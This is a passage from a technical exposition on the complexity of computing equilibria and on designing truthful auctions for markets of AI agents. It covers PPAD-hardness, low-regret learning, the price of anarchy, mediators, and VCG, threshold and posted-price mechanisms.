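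How hard it is to find such prices depends on what the teams want and how much error the operator tolerates, as Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*.

| Each team's benefit from a good | What the operator settles for | Finding the prices |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to the amount | Exact equilibrium | Polynomial time |
| Stops growing at a cap | Exact equilibrium, with a small fixed number of goods | Polynomial time |
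| Stops growing at a cap | Supply and demand that differ by a fixed amount below 1/9 of each good | PPAD-hard |
| Stops growing at a cap | Bundles worth at least half of each team's best | Polynomial time |
| Stops growing at a cap | Bundles within some small fixed percentage of each team's best | PPAD-hard, given the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture |

The conjecture in the last row is that a certain PPAD-complete circuit problem stays hard even if the solver may get a small fraction of the gates wrong. OpenAI has announced a proof. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes the announcement but still treats the conjecture as an assumption. Under that assumption, it extends hardness at a fixed error to another kind of market, in which participants spend artificial budgets on chances of receiving each item.

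Caps on useful quantity are common, since most computing jobs can use only so many processors. The practical solution is to sell a few broad resources instead of hundreds of narrow ones.

Auctions add uncertainty about rivals. A strategy is then a plan that sets a bid for every value the owner might have, and a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which each is best on average, given its bidder's beliefs about the others. The earlier formula of bidding $(n-1)/n$ of one's value is simple because all bidders share one belief and their values are evenly spread. *PURE-CIRCUIT* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) lists several hardness results for more complicated cases. Aviad Rubinstein proved that even approximate Bayesian equilibria are PPAD-hard to find at some fixed error. Other researchers showed the same for pay-your-bid auctions in which bidders hold different beliefs,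 and for advertising markets in which the platform stretches advertisers' budgets by entering them in only some auctions. Agents from different vendors, trained on different data, will probably hold different beliefs, which would put their auctions in the harder case.

### How close to equilibrium a computer can get

For two players with $N$ actions each, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found an approximation method in 2003 that takes less than exponential time. Suppose someone already knew an exact equilibrium and drew actions at random from each player's probabilities. After roughly $(\ln N)/\varepsilon^2$ draws, the sample would resemble the original so closely that playing it would be an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium. A computer that doesn't know the equilibrium can simply try every possible sample, which takes time

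$$N^{O((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows, but only with the logarithm of the game's size. It is still far too slow for practical use. With 100 actions and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 460 draws, ignoring constant factors, and so up to $100^{460}$ samples for each player. Checking every pair of subsets of actions would be quicker, since there are about $2^{200}$ pairs.

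No method can be much faster for every small error if "ETH for PPAD" holds, a plausible hypothesis that the line puzzle takes nearly exponential time. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) describes a proof by Rubinstein that, under this hypothesis, any algorithm needs time $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$ at some fixed error, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), Golowich used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to show that the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent is also nearly unavoidable as the error shrinks, given the same hypothesis and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

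Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best guaranteed error for two players was about 0.339 in 2008, then one third, and is now about 0.3095. For three players it is one half, and it approaches 1 as the number of players grows. With an error of 0.3095, an agent might still gain about 31% of the whole payoff range by switching strategies, so an operator can't use such an outcome to predict what agents will do.

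Deng and his co-authors then proved that, if ETH for PPAD holds, no single error below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players. Their October 2026 proof starts with a small game whose equilibria are hard to approximate and constructs a larger one in which the players' average payoff is close to zero, whatever they do. Unless their strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of the small game, each player could earn almost 1 by switching to a particular action. Any strategy profile of the larger game that is even slightly stable must therefore reveal such an equilibrium. The result still holds if the solver may ignore a fixed fraction of the players.

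The theorem matters less in practice than it may appear to. An existing algorithm reaches an error of 0.99 with up to 100 players, so games that are hard at that error need more than 100. With 101 players and two actions each, the full payoff table already has more than $10^{30}$ entries, so even an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the table's size would be impractical. The two-player lower bound should worry a market designer more.

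### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Many lower bounds in computer science, though not the ones above, rest on the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of $n$ true-or-false variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Under ETH, any algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

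$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent is smaller than any fixed multiple of $n$ once $n is large enough, but its ratio to $n$ falls very slowly. With constants ignored and natural logarithms used, the exponent is about $0.71n$ for a million variables and still about $0.36n$ for $10^{100}$ variables.

The new algorithms don't refute ETH for PPAD because its original wording is loose enough to allow them. The hypothesis is that the line puzzle takes time $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(n)}$, where $n$ is the size of the two programs and the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than $n$ by a factor of any fixed power of $\log n$. The algorithms speed up the puzzle slightly, since it can be translated into a 3-SAT formula of about the same size, but they reduce the exponent by less than a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. A version of the hypothesis without the tilde would now be false. The lower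 bounds of Rubinstein and of Deng and colleagues therefore stand, and the proofs of PPAD-hardness never used either hypothesis.

Results that relied on ordinary ETH need restating. One concerns the hardness of finding an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible, which an operator who cares about welfare would most want. Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only algorithms with running time $2^{L^{1-\epsilon}}$ for inputs of length $L$ and a constant $\epsilon > 0$. They show that typical ETH lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. A market designer who believed in September 2026 that good equilibria were too hard to find therefore has little reason to change that view.

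### Whether agents can learn their way to equilibrium

Defenders of Nash equilibrium often reply that players will get there eventually through experience. The early search-advertising robots didn't, since their bids kept cycling.

*Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) studies dynamics, which are rules for how players adjust their strategies over time. Earlier work had found a two-player game, with three actions each, in which no dynamic converges from every starting point to exactly the game's equilibria. That game depends on numerical coincidences among the payoffs, which almost all games lack, and the paper shows that suitable dynamics exist for games without them. In the simplest one, the players pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, slowing to a stop if they meet another equilibrium on the way. Players can't use this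 to learn an equilibrium, because they have to know it before they start.

They considered three families of such dynamics and proved that none can have steps that are quick to compute unless complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal. For the simplest family, P would have to equal PPAD. They conjecture that the same holds for all dynamics that reach equilibrium, but they also give evidence that the usual style of proof can't settle the question. The hardness of finding equilibria doesn't rule out a rule whose steps are quick to compute but exponentially many, though such a rule would be no more useful to a market than one with slow steps.

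Finding an equilibrium can require too much information as well as too much computation. Rubinstein showed that in games with $n$ players, finding even a strategy profile that leaves most of them nearly satisfied can take exponentially many look-ups in the payoff table. He and Yakov Babichenko later extended this result to the amount of communication needed when each player knows only its own payoffs. These bounds don't depend on any unproved hypothesis, so smarter agents and faster chips would not remove them.

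### What agents can learn: low regret

Agents can quickly reach a weaker kind of stability. In a repeated market, an agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, against the same moves by its rivals. A simple algorithm called Hedge keeps average regret small, even against hostile rivals.

Hedge starts by giving each of $n$ actions a weight of 1. After every round it multiplies each action's weight by $e^{\eta g}$, where $g$ is the payoff between 0 and 1 that the action would have earned and $\eta$ is a small learning rate. It then picks its next action with probability proportional to the weights. Let $G$ be the best action's total payoff over $T$ rounds and $\hat{G}$ be Hedge's own expected total. The sum of the weights must end up at least as large as the best action's weight, $e^{\eta G}$. In each round the sum grows by a factor of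 at most $e^{\eta h + \eta^2/8}$, where $h$ is Hedge's expected payoff in that round. Combining these facts gives

$$\eta G \le \ln n + \eta \hat{G} + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G - \hat{G} \le \frac{\ln n}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best choice of $\eta$ is $\sqrt{8 \ln n / T}$, which limits the average regret per round to

$$\frac{G - \hat{G}}{T} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}}.$$

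For 100 possible bids and an average regret of 0.01, $T$ is about 23,000 rounds. That takes less than six and a half hours at one auction a second, but 63 years at one a day. An agent that tolerates a regret of 0.1 needs only about 230 rounds. The number of actions matters much less, since a million possible bids would take only three times as many rounds as 100. The bound assumes that the agent can work out what every action would have earned, which in a pay-your-bid auction requires the operator to publish the highest rival bid. An agent that sees only its own result needs many more rounds, because it has to experiment.

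Suppose all agents have low regret, and they all repeat what they did in a past round picked at random. No agent could gain much on average by committing to a fixed action instead, before learning which round was picked. Game theorists call such a distribution over joint actions a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is one, but there are usually many others.

A correlated equilibrium is more demanding. A mediator draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player its part, and no player can gain by doing something else after hearing it. Agents approach this if they have low "swap regret", meaning that they couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. An operator that knows the payoffs can also compute a correlated equilibrium directly with linear programming. For two agents with 100 actions each, the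 linear program has 10,000 unknown probabilities and 19,800 constraints, which an ordinary solver can handle.

Negotiations with many turns are harder, because the number of complete plans can grow exponentially with the number of decision points. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that finding a correlated equilibrium over complete plans is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, but no one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. If the mediator reveals its advice one decision at a time, an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time.

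### Welfare without equilibrium

The price of anarchy is the best possible welfare divided by the lowest welfare that strategic play can produce. Researchers first calculated it for Nash equilibria, but for many auctions it can be bounded by assuming only that agents have low regret.

A pay-your-bid auction for one item shows how. Let $v$ be the highest value among $k$ bidders, $\bar{p}$ the average winning bid and $r$ the most that any bidder regrets on average. The bidder with value $v$ could always have bid $v/2$. In a round where this bid would have won, it would have gained $v/2$, and in any other round the winning bid was at least $v/2$. Either way, its gain would have been at least $v/2$ minus the winning bid, so its actual average gain is at least $v/2 - \bar{p} - r$. Each of the other bidders could have bid zero, so none of them loses more than $r$ on average. Welfare is the bidders'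 gains plus the seller's revenue, so on average

$$\text{welfare} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{v}{2} - \bar{p} - r\right) - (k-1)r + \bar{p} \;=\; \frac{v}{2} - kr.$$

If the highest value is 10 and five bidders each have regret of at most 0.1, average welfare is at least 4.5. The argument can be sharpened by having the bidder consider a random bid instead of $v/2$. This raises the guarantee, before subtracting regret, from half of the highest value to a fraction $1 - 1/e$ of it, or about 63%, which corresponds to a price of anarchy of about 1.58.

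The guarantee describes the worst case, so real auctions will often do much better. It is valuable because it assumes little. Nobody has to know how rivals' values are distributed, and agents don't have to settle on one equilibrium or stop adjusting their bids. If owners disclose their values, the operator can check the main assumption, that agents have low regret, by calculating regret from the bids. The guarantee doesn't cover how agents and the seller divide the gain, and agents with low regret may still collude.

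The 63% guarantee also holds when many items are sold in separate, simultaneous auctions, as long as no buyer needs particular items together. It fails when a buyer needs a combination, like A in the slot market.

When many items are for sale, even low regret can take too much computation to achieve. An agent choosing among ten possible bids on each of 30 items has $10^{30}$ combinations of bids. The Hedge bound would require only about 345,000 rounds, but the agent would have to update $10^{30}$ weights in each one. Constantinos Daskalakis and Vasilis Syrgkanis proved in 2016 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee low regret in general unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. This holds even for an agent that wants just one of the items, in auctions where winners pay the second-highest bid. They also proposed a weaker target that some agents can reach,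 in which an agent compares its results only with buying a fixed set of items at the prices that arose. This target still supports a welfare guarantee for some kinds of valuation, so an operator of a large multi-item auction should ask vendors for this kind of learning instead of standard low regret.

### When a mediator helps

Low regret doesn't determine which of several good outcomes agents choose. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an example in which two owners each choose a communication format for their negotiating agents. If both choose free-form language, the first owner gains 5 and the second gains 3. If both choose a structured format, the first gains 3 and the second gains 5. If the formats differ, each loses 2.

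Agreeing on either format is a Nash equilibrium with a welfare of 8. In another equilibrium, each owner picks its preferred format with probability 7/12, so the formats clash slightly more than half the time and average welfare falls to 11/6. A mediator can do better by tossing a fair coin and recommending the same format to both. Each owner then expects 4, and neither wants to disobey, because doing so would cause a clash and the owner would lose 2.

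Madmon and Tennenholtz also show how a mediator can influence the owners by promising money. It offers to pay each owner 8 if the formats clash because only that owner chose language. Language is then each owner's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing. But the owners must believe that the mediator would pay, and one faulty agent could make the promise expensive.

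A mediator can also remove options. In another of their examples, two owners choose between costly and cheap models, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. When both choose strategically, they pick cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gains 3.90. Banning the tool raises total welfare from 7.80 to 8.47, but the first owner's gain rises to 4.62 while the second's falls to 3.85. The second owner could fairly object that the mediator had favored the first.

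All of these methods require the mediator to know the payoffs at least roughly, but in most markets owners keep their payoffs private. Mediation is therefore more realistic for choices such as formats, time slots or protocols, where the operator can estimate the payoffs, than for prices.

### Whether worst-case hardness matters in real markets

A practical designer may object, with good reason, that PPAD-hardness concerns worst-case games, and that real markets look nothing like the games used to prove it, in which players are linked so that their strategies multiply numbers. Linear programming solves two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Equilibria can also be approximated efficiently in many anonymous games, where a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are. A large exchange for a standard good is close to anonymous, and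 computing a price that balances its bids and asks takes little more than sorting them.

The objection goes too far if it implies that hard games are isolated exceptions. Suppose an algorithm could quickly solve any game after small random changes to its payoffs. An equilibrium of the altered game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, so the algorithm would quickly find approximate equilibria in every game. Chen, Deng and Teng's theorem makes such an algorithm very unlikely. *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2022) shows how to generate hard instances at random, provided that two standard problems in cryptography are hard. But those instances come from cryptography, and nobody has shown that markets produce similar ones.

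The PURE-CIRCUIT paper removed much of the hope that approximate equilibria are hard to find only when the allowed error is too small to matter. That hope had remained because Rubinstein's methods gave no explicit constant for the error. In one class of games, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. If each player has two actions and may use only nearly best ones, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every error below one third and easy at one third.

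Agents may not play an equilibrium even when it can be computed. Liang and Xu's bargaining game was simple enough to solve, yet the language models departed from ideal play. The hardness results mean that an operator can't assume equilibrium play just because an equilibrium exists, and has to justify the prediction for the particular market. They don't show that a particular market will fail.

### Choosing a solution concept

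It is safest to assume as little about the agents as possible and to accept a stronger assumption only if a weaker one gives no useful guarantee. If the operator can use dominant-strategy truthful rules, it doesn't need to predict an equilibrium. If it can't, but the same agents meet thousands of times, choose among a manageable number of bids and can see what other bids would have earned, it should rely on the agents having low regret and look for rules with a small price of anarchy. If the agents mainly need to agree on one of several good outcomes and the operator knows roughly how much each outcome is worth to them, it can recommend one and check that no agent gains by ignoring the recommendation.

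An operator can reasonably base a market on a Nash or Bayesian equilibrium only if they can compute it, have ruled out worse equilibria, and have seen the actual agents play close to it in trials. An auction of many related items that is held rarely, with different bidders each time, will usually meet none of these conditions. In that case the operator should simplify the sale, for instance by offering fewer kinds of goods or posting prices, even if a more complex design is predicted to produce higher welfare in equilibrium.

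## Computing an allocation without losing truthfulness

Under dominant-strategy truthful rules such as VCG, no one has to predict how others will bid, but the operator can face a hard computation. When many agents want bundles from hundreds of items, the best allocation may be infeasible to compute, and using a good but suboptimal one usually removes the incentive to bid truthfully.

### Choosing the winners

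Computer scientists call this task winner determination. It is NP-hard even if each agent wants only one bundle and reports its value honestly, as Lehmann, O’Callaghan and Shoham (2002) show in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*. Their proof uses the NP-hard problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no two directly linked. Each point becomes an agent, each link becomes an item, and every agent bids 1 for the bundle of all links that touch its point. Two agents want the same item exactly when a link joins their points, so a group of agents can all win exactly when no two of their points are linked. The best welfare therefore equals the size of the largest such group, and an operator who could always find the best set of winners quickly could also solve the network problem quickly.

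Even approximating the best allocation is hard in the worst case. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare it achieves, on the input where it does worst. With $m$ items, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm that never errs. For 10,000 items, $\sqrt{m}$ is 100, so a fast algorithm may find only around 1% of the possible welfare on some inputs.

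Real sales are often much easier. A solver gives each bid a variable that equals 1 if the bid wins and 0 if it loses, and maximises total value subject to selling no item twice. It first allows fractions, which turns the problem into a linear program that it can solve quickly and whose optimal value is an upper bound on welfare. In the slot market, accepting a fraction $x$ of A's bid earns $10x$ but displaces $13x$ from B and C, so the bound is 13. Serving B and C reaches that bound and is therefore optimal. If three agents each bid 1 for a different pair out of three items, the linear program accepts half of every bid for a total of 1.5, although only one bid can really win. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one in which a chosen bid wins and one in which it loses, and keeps splitting. It drops any branch whose upper bound is no higher than the value of an allocation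 it has already found. The number of branches can grow exponentially, but on many inputs the bounds eliminate nearly all of them.

Mu'alem and Nisan (2002), in *Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions*, already considered the available allocation methods good enough for most practical purposes. Nisan's 2014 survey reports that the FCC, the US communications regulator, had software for buying back broadcasters' spectrum that provably reached 97% of the best possible efficiency. Sales of about ten items are easy to solve whatever the bids, because a computer can work through every bundle. An operator should therefore try an exact solver first. If the solver proves that it has found the optimum, both with all bidders present and with each winner removed in turn, VCG works as intended, but VCG can lose truthfulness when the allocation is only near-optimal, even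 at 97%.

### How a good approximation breaks honesty

Lehmann and colleagues studied a greedy rule that ranks bids by value divided by the square root of bundle size. It goes down the ranking and accepts every bid that doesn't conflict with one already accepted. In the slot market, A scores $10/\sqrt{2} \approx 7.07$, C scores 7 and B scores 6. A ranks first and takes both slots, so welfare is 10 instead of 13.

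The rule has the best worst-case guarantee that one can expect from a fast algorithm, a ratio of $\sqrt{m}$. Suppose a winning bid $b_i$ for $s_i$ items blocks several bids $b_j$ that belong to the best allocation. Each blocked bid has a score no higher than the winner's, so $b_j \le b_i \sqrt{s_j}/\sqrt{s_i}$. The blocked bundles don't overlap and each contains one of the winner's items, so there are at most $s_i$ of them, with at most $m$ items in total. The sum of their square roots is largest when they are all the same size, which gives

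$$\sum_j b_j \;\le\; \frac{b_i}{\sqrt{s_i}} \sum_j \sqrt{s_j} \;\le\; \frac{b_i}{\sqrt{s_i}} \sqrt{s_i\, m} \;=\; \sqrt{m}\; b_i .$$

Kesselheim's *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) gives an example that comes close to the limit. One agent bids slightly more than $\sqrt{m}$ for all $m$ items, and $m$ others each bid 1 for a different item. With 10,000 items, the greedy rule's allocation is worth about 100, while the best allocation is worth 10,000.

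Suppose the operator runs the greedy rule and charges VCG-style payments. A's presence reduces the others' total value from 13 to 0, so an honest A pays 13 for a pair worth 10 and loses 3. If A bids 9 instead, its score falls to 6.36, C overtakes it, and A pays nothing. C can also profit by lying. If A and B are honest and C bids 8, C ranks first and shuts A out, B gets the morning, and C pays $10 - 6 = 4$ for a slot worth 7.

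Both lies steer the greedy rule to the better allocation, and this is no accident. VCG-style payments tie an agent's gain to total welfare, so an agent profits from a lie only if the lie helps the algorithm, as Nisan and Ronen (2007) explain in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*. That may sound harmless, but an agent can't know which lie will help unless it knows the other bids, and several agents guessing at once can make things worse. In one of their examples, a flawed algorithm sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Three bidders value it at 2 million, 1.7 million and 1 million. The two strongest each try to bid below the other, and the weakest may end up with the item. (Their own remedy, a "second-chance" mechanism, lets agents suggest better inputs to the algorithm so that they needn't lie.)

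Nisan and Ronen proved that almost every approximation has this defect. They call an algorithm reasonable if an item that only one agent wants always goes to that agent. With VCG-style payments, a reasonable algorithm for selling bundles is truthful only if it always finds the optimum.

Even rounding can break truthfulness. In an example from Nisan's survey, two agents each value one unit of a good at 1.9 and two units at 3.1, and the algorithm rounds these values down to 1 and 3 before optimising. It then gives both units to one agent and charges that agent 3.1, for a gain of zero. If that agent instead claimed that one unit was worth 3, it would get one unit for 1.2 and gain 0.7.

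The payments can also become absurd. When analysts put the FCC's 97% solutions into the VCG formula, some of the payments were negative. A VCG payment is the difference between two large totals. If both are near 1,000, an error of 3% in either one is about 30, which is six times a true payment of 5.

### Threshold payments for agents that want one bundle

The greedy rule can be made truthful by changing the payment. Suppose each winner pays the lowest bid with which it would still have won. A wins as long as its bid divided by $\sqrt{2}$ exceeds C's 7, so it pays $7\sqrt{2} \approx 9.90$, gains 0.10, and can't do better by lying. B or C would have to bid more than 7.07 to get ahead of A and would then pay 7.07, which is more than a slot is worth to either of them. Honesty is now a dominant strategy for all three, although welfare is still only 10.

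Mu'alem and Nisan study agents that each want one bundle, where the operator knows the bundle but not its value to the agent. They prove that a mechanism in which losers pay nothing is dominant-strategy truthful if and only if its allocation rule is monotone and each winner pays its threshold. Monotone means that a winner who raises its bid still wins, and the threshold is the bid above which an agent wins and below which it loses. Under a monotone rule, the other bids fix an agent's threshold, so its own bid determines only whether it wins. The agent wants to win when its value is above the threshold and lose when its value is below, and an honest bid achieves both.

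The operator can find each winner's threshold without a formula by rerunning the algorithm with different bids and halving the interval each time. This takes about 20 runs per winner if there are a million possible bids.

The operator knows an agent's bundle when, for example, the agent needs every link on a fixed route through a network. Lehmann and colleagues' greedy rule is truthful even if the bundle is private, because asking for unneeded items only lowers a bid's score and leaving out a needed one makes the bundle useless. They also mention an auction of timber rights in New Zealand where bidders came close to wanting one particular bundle each, since most wanted all the sites in one area.

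Ordinary engineering tricks can violate monotonicity. Nisan's survey gives an example with 12 units for sale. Three agents each offer 7 for four units, and four agents each offer 5.9 for three. To save time, the algorithm rounds bids down to multiples of a step equal to one seventh of the highest bid. The step is 1 at first, so the first group's bids total 21 steps, the second group's total 20, and the first group wins. If one agent in the first group raises its offer to 7.1, the step rises slightly above 1. Its two partners' bids now round down to six steps each instead of seven, so the second group wins by 20 steps to 19, and the agent loses because it bid more.

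Running two monotone algorithms and taking the better result may not be monotone either. Mu'alem and Nisan showed that it is if, in each algorithm, raising an agent's bid never increases the welfare of the result while the agent is losing and never decreases it while the agent is winning. Greedy rules of this kind satisfy the condition, and so does an exhaustive search through all sets of up to $k$ bids. In the slot market, a search through pairs of bids finds B and C, so the better of the two results has a welfare of 13, and the thresholds are 3 for B and 4 for C, as under VCG. A commercial solver stopped at a time limit has no such guarantee, because a slightly different bid can lead it to search a different branch.

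For agents of this simple kind, requiring truthfulness does not weaken the worst-case guarantee. Combining these methods gives a ratio of $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, which matched the best known algorithm that ignored incentives when Mu'alem and Nisan wrote. The method fails when an agent would accept either of two bundles at different values, because a single threshold no longer describes its choices.

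### Optimising over fewer allocations

For richer valuations, the operator can keep VCG but consider fewer allocations. It fixes a list of allocations before seeing any bids, finds the exact best one on the list, and computes VCG payments from the same list. No report can lead to an outcome that isn't on the list, so the usual argument for honesty still applies. Researchers call such rules maximal-in-range. By Nisan and Ronen's theorem, the choice of list is essentially the only freedom an operator has when using VCG payments.

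The shortest useful list contains only the allocations that give everything to one agent. In the slot market, A wins the pair and pays 7, which is C's value for the pair. With $n$ agents, this rule achieves at least $1/n$ of the maximum welfare.

Much more is possible when the units are identical. Nisan's survey describes a method by Shahar Dobzinski and Nisan that, for $n$ agents, divides the units into $n^2$ equal blocks and sells only whole blocks. With ten agents and 10,000 processor-hours, there are 100 blocks of 100 hours. This method always achieves at least half of the best possible welfare. In the best allocation without blocks, the agent with the most hours must have at least 1,000. If that agent accounts for at least half of the welfare, giving it all the blocks achieves that half. Otherwise the other nine account for more than half, and the operator can use the 1,000 hours to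 round each of them up to whole blocks, which takes less than 100 hours per agent.

No maximal-in-range rule can guarantee more than half the optimum with a practical number of questions to the agents. If truthfulness were not required, a fast algorithm could get within any chosen percentage of the optimum.

The problem is harder when the items differ. Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, build on the older idea of dividing $m$ items into about $\log m$ chunks. An agent can then receive only about $m$ different bundles, few enough for it to report a value for each. But a single division may put two very valuable items in the same chunk, so they can't go to different agents. Qiu and Weinberg therefore use many random divisions and let each agent's bundle consist of chunks from any one of them. For every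 small set of items, some division probably puts them all in separate chunks, so the rule can allocate the $\log m$ most important items optimally. The resulting ratio is of order $m/\log m$, and they prove that no maximal-in-range rule with polynomial communication can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

### Posted prices and random choices

An operator with data from earlier sales can avoid the optimisation by posting a price for each item. Agents arrive one at a time, and each buys the bundle it likes best from what remains. As with a single good, agents have no reason to misstate what they want.

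For a single item, a good price is one at which the item sells with probability one half. Call this price $p$ and let $V$ be the highest of the agents' values, which vary independently. The seller earns $p/2$ on average. Each agent finds the item still available with probability at least one half, whatever its own value, so together the agents gain at least half of the average of $V - p$. Adding the two gives

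$$\text{welfare} \;\ge\; \frac{p}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[V] - p}{2} \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[V]}{2}.$$

The same idea extends to many items if agents have "XOS" valuations. An agent with an XOS valuation has several lists of item values, and a bundle is worth its highest total on any of those lists. For example, a team has an XOS valuation if it will run one of two projects and values each machine separately within each project. A's valuation is not XOS, because neither slot is worth anything to A without the other.

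Earlier researchers looked for prices at which every item sells with probability one half, a problem that resembled finding a Nash equilibrium among the items' prices. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, instead look for something closer to a correlated equilibrium. A learning algorithm for each item simulates sales on past valuations and adjusts the item's price to keep swap regret low. The operator then draws prices at random from what the algorithms learned. This guarantees a ratio of $2 + \varepsilon$ in polynomial time, provided that simulated agents can report their favourite bundle at given prices (a demand query). For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of past profiles needed grows only as $\log\log m$. No rule can beat a ratio of 2 when agents arrive in sequence, even for one item.

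The guarantee assumes that agents' values are independent of one another and that the operator knows the agents' arrival order. Independence is the more doubtful assumption in a market for computing power, because a popular new product could raise many owners' values at once.

A mechanism can use random choices in place of past data. A randomised mechanism is universally truthful if it picks at random from a set of mechanisms that are each dominant-strategy truthful, so honesty is best whichever one it picks. For XOS valuations, researchers have brought the ratio of such mechanisms down from order $\log^2 m$ in 2006 to $(\log\log m)^2$ in 2021, and Rubinstein and Singla have now reached $\log\log m$. These formulas omit constants and describe growth, so they don't predict the ratio in a given market. At 10,000 items, $\log^2 m$ is about 177, which is worse than the $\sqrt{m} = 100$ that a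 simple rule without randomness had already achieved in 2005.

For general valuations, in which some items may be valuable only together, as A's slots are, a universally truthful randomized mechanism from 2006 achieves an approximation ratio of order $\sqrt{m}$. No fast algorithm can achieve a better order, even without the truthfulness requirement. The guarantee covers only average welfare, however, so welfare in a particular sale may be low.

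Some randomised rules make honesty best only on average over the coin tosses. Nisan's survey explains one for identical units, by Dobzinski and Shaddin Dughmi, that cancels the whole sale with a small probability. That probability is higher when the quantities allocated are less "round", where a rounder number is one that can be halved evenly more times. The rule chooses the allocation with the highest expected welfare, taking the chance of cancellation into account. A slightly larger but less round quantity is then rarely worth considering, so the computer has few candidates to search and can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum. But an owner who dislikes risk may not accept a rule that makes honesty best only on average, and most operators would struggle to explain why they had cancelled a sale at random.

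### Making an existing algorithm honest with a prior

An operator who already has a good allocation algorithm may prefer to fix its incentives without changing the algorithm itself. This "black-box reduction" is possible if the operator knows how owners' values are distributed (a prior).

Suppose an agent wants one item and its value is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 6. Averaged over the other agents' values, the algorithm gives it the item with probability 0.2 if it reports 1, 0.7 if it reports 4 and 0.5 if it reports 6. These probabilities aren't monotone, because they fall between 4 and 6, so no payments can make the agent report honestly at both of those values. The operator can fix this by tossing a fair coin whenever the agent reports 4 or 6 to choose which of the two numbers to pass to the algorithm. The probability of winning is then 0.6 for both reports. The algorithm still receives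 1, 4 and 6 equally often, so the other agents' prospects don't change.

The agent pays 1 if it wins after reporting 1, and 3 if it wins after reporting 4 or 6. With a value of 6, it expects to gain $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ by reporting truthfully and $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ by reporting 1. With a value of 4, it expects to gain 0.6 whether it reports 4 or 1. The repair also raises the average value the agent receives, from 2 to about 2.07, because the agent wins less often when its value is 4 and more often when its value is 6.

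Bundles have no such natural order from low to high. Nisan's survey cites a 2011 method by Jason Hartline, Robert Kleinberg and Azarakhsh Malekian that uses matching instead. The operator draws a batch of substitute valuations from the prior and mixes the agent's report with other valuations drawn the same way. It pairs each valuation in the mix with a substitute to maximize total expected value, where a pair's value is what an agent with that valuation would expect from the outcome the algorithm gives the substitute. The algorithm then runs on the substitute paired with the agent's report. The pairing problem is small enough to solve exactly, so VCG prices for the pairing make honesty optimal even though the algorithm is only approximate.

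This is attractive because the operator can improve the algorithm later without proving anything new about incentives. But honesty is the best strategy only on average, and only if the others are honest and the prior is right. A prior over thirty-item valuations is a lot to estimate, and the operator has to run the algorithm many times to learn what each substitute would receive on average. The method seems best suited to large, repeated markets in which owners' needs fall into a few familiar types.

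### What honesty costs for richer valuations

The loss from requiring truthfulness depends on how items interact. A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. It is submodular if an extra item never adds more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one contained in it. Gross substitutes is the most restrictive class in the table. Under it, when some prices rise, the agent never drops an item whose price stayed the same. Every gross-substitutes valuation is submodular, every submodular one is XOS, and every XOS one is subadditive.

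The algorithmic results come from a summary in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025). The best mechanisms and maximal-in-range limits for the first four classes come from Qiu and Weinberg. The dominant-strategy limits follow from *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026). All ratios are for rules that use no randomness and have agents send only a polynomial amount of information. Ratios that depend on $m$ omit constant factors.

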